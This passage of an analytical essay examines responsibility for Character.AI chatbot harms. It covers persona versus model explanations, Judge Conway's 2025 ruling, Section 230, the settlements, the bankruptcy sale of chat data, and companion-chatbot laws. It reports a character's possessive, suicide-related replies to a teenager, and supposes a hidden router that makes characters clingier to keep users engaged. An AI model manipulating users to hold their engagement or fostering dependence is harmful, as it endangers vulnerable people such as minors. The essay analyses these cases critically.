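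If the chats Character.AI trained its model on made clear that a cruel line belonged to a villain, the training should have taught the model to play villains without making its other characters cruel. But when other researchers trained copies of Llama to play characters, the models refused fewer harmful requests afterwards, so training on clearly marked roleplay may not be completely safe either.

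A harmful tendency might also belong to no persona. Marks and colleagues describe one view in which the model is like a computer's operating system, neutral machinery that runs the personas. On the opposite view, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own aims that wears the assistant as a mask. An intermediate view adds a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to run. *The persona selection model* gives the hypothetical example of a developer training a chatbot to keep people engaged. The chatbot might learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and switch to a different personality. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if none of its personalities did.

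On Character.AI, a router of this kind could make Edmund clingier whenever a user seemed about to leave. Marrowfan's definition wouldn't mention it, and someone reading a single chat would see only a lonely man who hated goodbyes. Such a router would seriously undermine the company's claim that users shape the characters. No published evidence shows that the company's model works this way, and Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence about language models in general settles which view is right.

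They do report evidence that a trained model isn't entirely neutral. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide whether the user posed a probability problem or asked for help with mass poisoning. Although it was writing the user's words, it wrote the result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the model before assistant training typically gave the two results about equal chances. The trained model also changed the subject whenever it had to continue a document that gave instructions for making anthrax and had no assistant in it. A developer can evidently train some limits that hold no matter who is supposed to be speaking, so it is harder to excuse a missing limit by saying that the character would never have stopped.

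### How both explanations can be true

The persona and the model can both explain the Daenerys character's replies, just as a blow and the glass's fragility both explain why a glass breaks. Her name, her definition and the chat may have triggered a tendency the model acquired in training. The two explanations conflict only if someone treats either as complete.

Almost any model that has learned from novels can write a jealous line if a user tries hard enough, so "the model did it" can be true and still mean very little. A useful measure of a model's disposition would be how little prompting it takes to get such a reply. Similarly, we call a wine glass fragile because it breaks with much less force than a car windscreen, though both can be broken. The model's disposition explains a great deal when an ordinary confession is enough to bring out a possessive reply, as it was with Qwen. It explains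 less when a creator has followed detailed instructions for building an anorexia coach and a user has rejected eight mild replies to get a harsh one.

Setzer's chats are somewhere in between. He wanted a romance and edited some replies, but the quoted messages don't show him asking the character to be jealous or to encourage him to die.

### Why the cause doesn't settle the blame

Suppose a guest with a peanut allergy falls ill after eating a slice of cake. The cake's power to harm him is extrinsic, like the key's power to open the door, because it depends on his immune system. His allergy is part of the cause, but nobody would blame him for having it. The baker may be to blame if she knew about the allergy and kept quiet, or blameless if he had told no one and had ignored a clear label, even though the cake causes the same reaction in both cases.

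The same is true of a chatbot. If researchers traced the request for loyalty entirely to the Daenerys character's definition, the company might still be at fault for letting a possessive lover chat with a 14-year-old. If they traced it to the weights, the company might have an excuse, provided nobody could reasonably have found the tendency in 2023. The founders' own warnings about how people respond to humanlike programs would weaken that excuse.

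At least on the role-play account, the model can't be blamed, because it has no intentions. A harmful reply can be traced through the model's weights to the people who trained it and put it in front of children, and to what they knew at the time. It can also be traced through the character's text to the creator, who may have known much less. If Edmund tells a suicidal teenager to live for him, marrowfan's description is part of the reason, but marrowfan only invented a lonely lighthouse keeper, and the company doesn't let creators read the chats.

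## How courts and lawmakers have assigned responsibility

Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, was the only judge to rule on the substance of Megan Garcia's lawsuit before the parties settled it. She issued her order in May 2025, after Character Technologies, its founders and Google asked her to dismiss the case.

### What the judge decided

When a defendant files a motion to dismiss, the judge decides whether the plaintiff's allegations, taken as true, could plausibly make the defendant liable. Neither side has to prove anything yet. If Sam sued over an insult from Beatrix Loam and alleged that the company had trained its model to be rude, the judge would have to accept that allegation as true at this stage. The company could dispute it later with its own records.

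In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida wrote that users' inputs influence custom characters, but that the characters "rely primarily on Character A.I.'s programming and training data". The sentence is in the background section, where she was restating Garcia's complaint, so it is not a ruling for the families. She had heard no evidence about how much a user-written definition contributes to what a character says. Experiments on other role-playing models suggest that the sentence would be true of only some characters.

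Conway let nearly all the claims go ahead, including negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact, and any such conduct was directed at Setzer rather than his mother.

In her reasoning on negligence, Conway considered whether the company had a special duty to prevent Setzer's suicide. Florida law can impose that duty on someone who has custody of another person, as a hospital does with a confined patient. Garcia's lawyers conceded that the company never had physical custody of Setzer. They argued that its control over the service was enough, but Conway noted that they cited no authority for this.

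The judge found a duty on a more general ground. In Florida, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control the risk. On the facts Garcia alleged, the company had created such a risk by releasing Character.AI to the public. This reasoning didn't depend on who had written the Daenerys character. Garcia would still have had to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused her son's death.

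Conway also let the claims against Google proceed. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the product and supplied cloud services suited to Character.AI's needs, which could make Google liable as the maker of a component. Conway wrote that Google wouldn't be liable merely because Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had published.

### The app and the ideas in it

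Under Florida's strict liability rules, a plaintiff must prove that a product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service rather than a product. Courts also generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. In 2002, for example, a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims over the ideas in games and films that had allegedly led someone to kill.

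Apps are harder to classify. Conway drew on a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app had distracted the driver. The trial judge in that case treated the app as a product because the claim was about its design, not any idea it expressed.

She applied the same distinction to Character.AI, which she treated as a product only where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app. She listed four complaints about design: the app didn't confirm users' ages, it lacked ways to report problems, its characters had human mannerisms, and users couldn't exclude indecent content. Garcia's complaints about the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide concerned content, but the judge reasoned that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible.

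Eric Goldman, a professor of internet law at Santa Clara University, calls this distinction "illusory". In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also regards design choices as part of a developer's expression, which the First Amendment should protect. He thinks product liability should never apply to anything intangible.

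Conway's four examples are not equally convincing. An age check happens before the user reads any dialogue, and a button for reporting problems doesn't change the dialogue. But a filter for indecent content depends on what a character says, and mannerisms are themselves content, because removing "Uhm" from a nervous character's lines changes what the character says.

The Daenerys character's request that Setzer stay faithful would be just as hard to classify. A family could call it the product of defective training, the company could call it a line of dialogue, and both could be right. So Goldman is right that the distinction is unreliable for some of the most important evidence, but it still works for an age check.

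Another of his arguments is out of date. He wrote that the First Amendment categorically prohibits governments from requiring age checks online, "until we hear otherwise". In June 2025, about a month after Conway's order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The ruling doesn't settle what a state can require of a general chatbot service.

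Goldman also worries that developers might stop letting other companies build on their models if they could be liable for any resulting harm. This concern applies to Character.AI's later use of some models that outsiders had developed. Conway's order is a little reassuring for those developers, because she required more than a resemblance between the technologies.

### Speech and the rights of users

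The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users had a right to receive what the characters said. People generally can't assert someone else's rights in court, but judges often let sellers assert their customers' rights. In 1976 the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that allowed women but not men aged 18 to 20 to buy weak beer. Judge Conway decided that Character Technologies was in a similar position and could assert its users' rights.

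The company still had to show that the characters' output was speech. Judge Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that it was. The defendants had compared Character.AI to video games and social media, but in her view they hadn't explained how the output resembled protected expression.

Conway found a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media more helpful. Barrett reasoned that if programmers write an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position, the algorithm carries out their choice. She wondered whether the same was true if a company told an AI model to remove "hateful" posts and let the model decide which posts were hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to the second case.

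That comparison is less convincing for a character with a detailed definition. When marrowfan writes that Beatrix scolds visitors before helping them, a person has chosen at least part of the message. If a creator supplies only a famous name, much less human choice goes into any particular reply. The order doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Goldman objects that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the proper question is who is speaking. He partly blames the defendants for relying on their users' rights. This left them free to deny in other lawsuits that they were the publisher, but it gave up some of their strongest arguments. He adds that Barrett's musings aren't law, and that Conway didn't discuss an Illinois ruling that rejected similar addiction claims about the gaming platform Roblox.

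Goldman's definition is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much protection a company should have for words that nobody at the company chose, and Conway hadn't settled that either. After seeing more evidence, she could have decided that the replies were speech, and Garcia might then have lost some or all of her claims.

The same week, a state judge in Georgia gave considerable weight to a warning label in radio host Mark Walters's defamation suit against OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned that its output could be wrong and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Character.AI's notice that its characters' words were made up served a similar purpose, though a 14-year-old in love is a very different reader from a sceptical journalist.

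### Section 230 and four pieces of text

Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for other people's content, best fits the company's argument about users. If a user libels a neighbour in a forum, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not the forum.

Garcia's lawyers pointed to the law's exception for anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the content. Taken literally, those words could remove protection from almost any website, since even a text box helps a user create something. Many courts therefore look for a *material contribution*, meaning that the service helped make the content unlawful rather than just displaying it.

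The leading example is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which a federal appeals court in California decided in 2008. The website required people to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and to choose their roommate preferences from menus. Fair housing groups said this was illegal discrimination. The court refused to protect the site from liability for the questions and menus, because the site had helped make the answers potentially unlawful. It did protect the site from liability for an open comments box, where users could write whatever they liked.

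No court applied the test to Setzer's chats. The table shows the likely result if someone sued the company over each of four kinds of text on Character.AI.

| Text | Who chose the words | Would Section 230 protect the company? |
|---|---|---|
| A greeting that a user wrote | The character's creator | Probably |
| A definition that a user wrote | The character's creator | Probably for the definition itself, but not necessarily for the replies it prompts |
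| A generated reply | The model, influenced by the context | Probably not, though a harmful definition would give the company a better argument |
| An edited reply | The user and the model | Probably for what the user added |

The greeting is like the comments box. If marrowfan typed a libel about a neighbour into Beatrix's greeting, the company would be protected because it would have supplied only the space for it. It would not have that protection for a greeting that its own staff wrote.

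Character.AI could also weaken its legal position by promoting a greeting that a user wrote. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after the app showed her a dangerous challenge. In 2025 another federal appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in a case about Facebook.

A definition is also written by a user, but Sam would probably never see it. Any harm to her would come through Beatrix's replies, so the company would have to argue that those replies were marrowfan's information, which the model had only passed on.

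That argument is hard to make about most generated replies, because the model writes the sentences. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry and polemics went beyond selecting other people's content and wouldn't be protected. But his remark wasn't a ruling, and courts have protected search engines that automatically extract and shorten other people's text.

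The company's defence would be strongest if a reply closely repeated a harmful character definition. If marrowfan had written "Tell visitors that the neighbour is a thief" and the model had done so, marrowfan would have supplied the libel. This defence would be much harder to apply to the Daenerys character's request that Setzer stay faithful, unless the character's missing definition asked for something similar.

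The *Roommates* judges gave a useful example for edited replies. A website keeps its protection if it corrects the spelling in a user's post, but loses it if it deletes "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal an artwork, because the deletion creates the libel.

The same reasoning can apply to a user's edits. If Sam changes Beatrix's "Don't give up" to "Give up", the harmful meaning comes from Sam, but if Sam only corrects a comma in a cruel reply, the cruelty still comes from the model. A court would therefore need the original text of Setzer's edited replies to know whose content they were. The model would still have generated any later reply he left unedited, even if his edit had influenced it.

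The district court's order discusses the defendants' arguments in detail but never mentions Section 230, which suggests that the defendants didn't rely on it when they sought dismissal. They might have raised it later if the case had continued.

Section 230 wouldn't have blocked all of Garcia's claims. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sue Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over a feature that displayed how fast a user was travelling. The court ruled that Section 230 didn't apply because the parents were complaining about Snap's own design, not about anyone's messages. Garcia's complaints about age checks and reporting were similar.

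### The settlements and the state lawsuits

More families sued while Garcia's case was pending. Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* records three lawsuits in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York. In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. The filings announcing the agreements didn't give the terms.

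Because the lawsuit over Setzer's death was settled, no court decided whether Character.AI was defective, whether a defect caused his death or whether the creator of a character shares the blame for its replies. Other judges can still cite Conway's order, but a federal trial court's ruling doesn't bind them.

Other disputes might never have reached a judge. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a parent who was suing Character.AI described pressure to accept arbitration, a private alternative to court. By the parent's account, the company warned that the family would otherwise face years of appeals, then refused to take part once they had filed for arbitration.

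The families' settlements don't prevent states from suing. Kentucky is seeking civil penalties, the surrender of profits and court orders against the company, according to State AG Report. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, a law firm, notes that the state also accuses the company of hiding how it used children's data and of repurposing users' data to fine-tune its model. A court could decide the data claims without determining who wrote any character.

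Who wrote the character could matter more in Pennsylvania's lawsuit over Emilie, which allegedly claimed to have a medical licence. If a user wrote in Emilie's profile that she had a licence, the company could argue that the false claim was the user's. But the state could reply that the company's model repeated it to someone asking for medical help.

Kentucky's case was still active on 7 October 2026, when the state filed its unredacted complaint. Five days later the company filed for bankruptcy.

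### Bankruptcy and the chat records

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company attributed its bankruptcy to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It filed under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company said it would wind the service down if no suitable buyer appeared.

Bankruptcy automatically halts most private lawsuits against a company. Families with new claims, and those still waiting for settlement money, would have to seek payment through the bankruptcy alongside other creditors. Lawsuits against other defendants, such as the founders or Google, could normally continue.

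An exception lets governments keep enforcing laws that protect the public, so Kentucky could continue to seek an order against the company, and a court could set a penalty. But the state could collect the money only through the bankruptcy process.

The company sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, existing claims generally remain against the bankrupt company and the sale proceeds. In early December, the company announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the platform, brand and AI models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney won certain legal claims the company held and a licence to some of its technology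 for $20 million.

Both deals need the court's approval, and the judge has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026. If he approves them, a new owner will be able to change the characters, but most of the responsibility for past harm will stay with a company that no longer runs the service. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company had tried to keep the buyer's backer secret. It identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, after the judge made disclosure a condition of accepting the opening bid.

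The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) describes an objection by 42 attorneys general to a planned sale that included users' chats. They said the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million U.S. accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and that the buyer wouldn't have to honour requests to delete data.

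The records also included risk scores for users the company had flagged. These could help show what the company knew about individual users, depending on what the scores measured and when it began assigning them.

States asked for protections in October. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's standard contract for buyers contained none of the states' nine conditions. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, urged the court to pause the sale of the models too, because the company might have built them from data it had no right to use.

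The company has since said that no accounts or data belonging to under-18 users will go to the buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it said other users' information would transfer so they could keep their characters and chat histories.

Leaving minors' data out of the sale protects their privacy but could make it harder to investigate what happened to them. If Setzer's account listed his real age, his chats would stay with the old company. That company may soon have few employees, because Disney plans to hire most of them. The buyer might get the Daenerys character's definition, if an adult created it, and any older models the company has kept. Anyone rerunning the character's replies could then need records from both companies, and a court can order both to preserve them.

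### Duties on whoever runs the service

Some legislators have avoided the argument over who authored a character's words by regulating the service's operator. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It defines an operator as anyone who makes a platform for such chatbots available to users in the state. If Smirks and Pangs takes over Character.AI, it will have the same duties, even if the sale contract omits them.

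An operator must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. It must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

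Even if Marrowfan wrote in Edmund's definition that he never mentions hotlines or admits to being software, the operator would still have to provide the crisis referral and any disclosure the law required. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law exempts some video game characters, but only if they stick to the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm. Most Character.AI characters will talk about almost anything, so they wouldn't qualify, even though the company compares them to game characters.

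SB 243 was passed after Setzer's death and would have covered only some of what happened to him. It would have required a crisis referral when he told Daenerys that he thought about killing himself. It is less clear whether his promise to "come home" would have counted as expressing suicidal thoughts. For known minors, the rule on sexual material covers explicit images and statements telling the minor to engage in explicit conduct, so a character could still ask a 14-year-old to ignore other women.

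New York has had a similar law since November 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them regularly that they aren't talking to a human. Its definition of a companion includes remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, a feature that families have criticised.

Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was partly at fault. In a lawsuit over Edmund, the operator couldn't blame the model, but it could blame marrowfan for what the definition contained or the user for how they had edited the replies.
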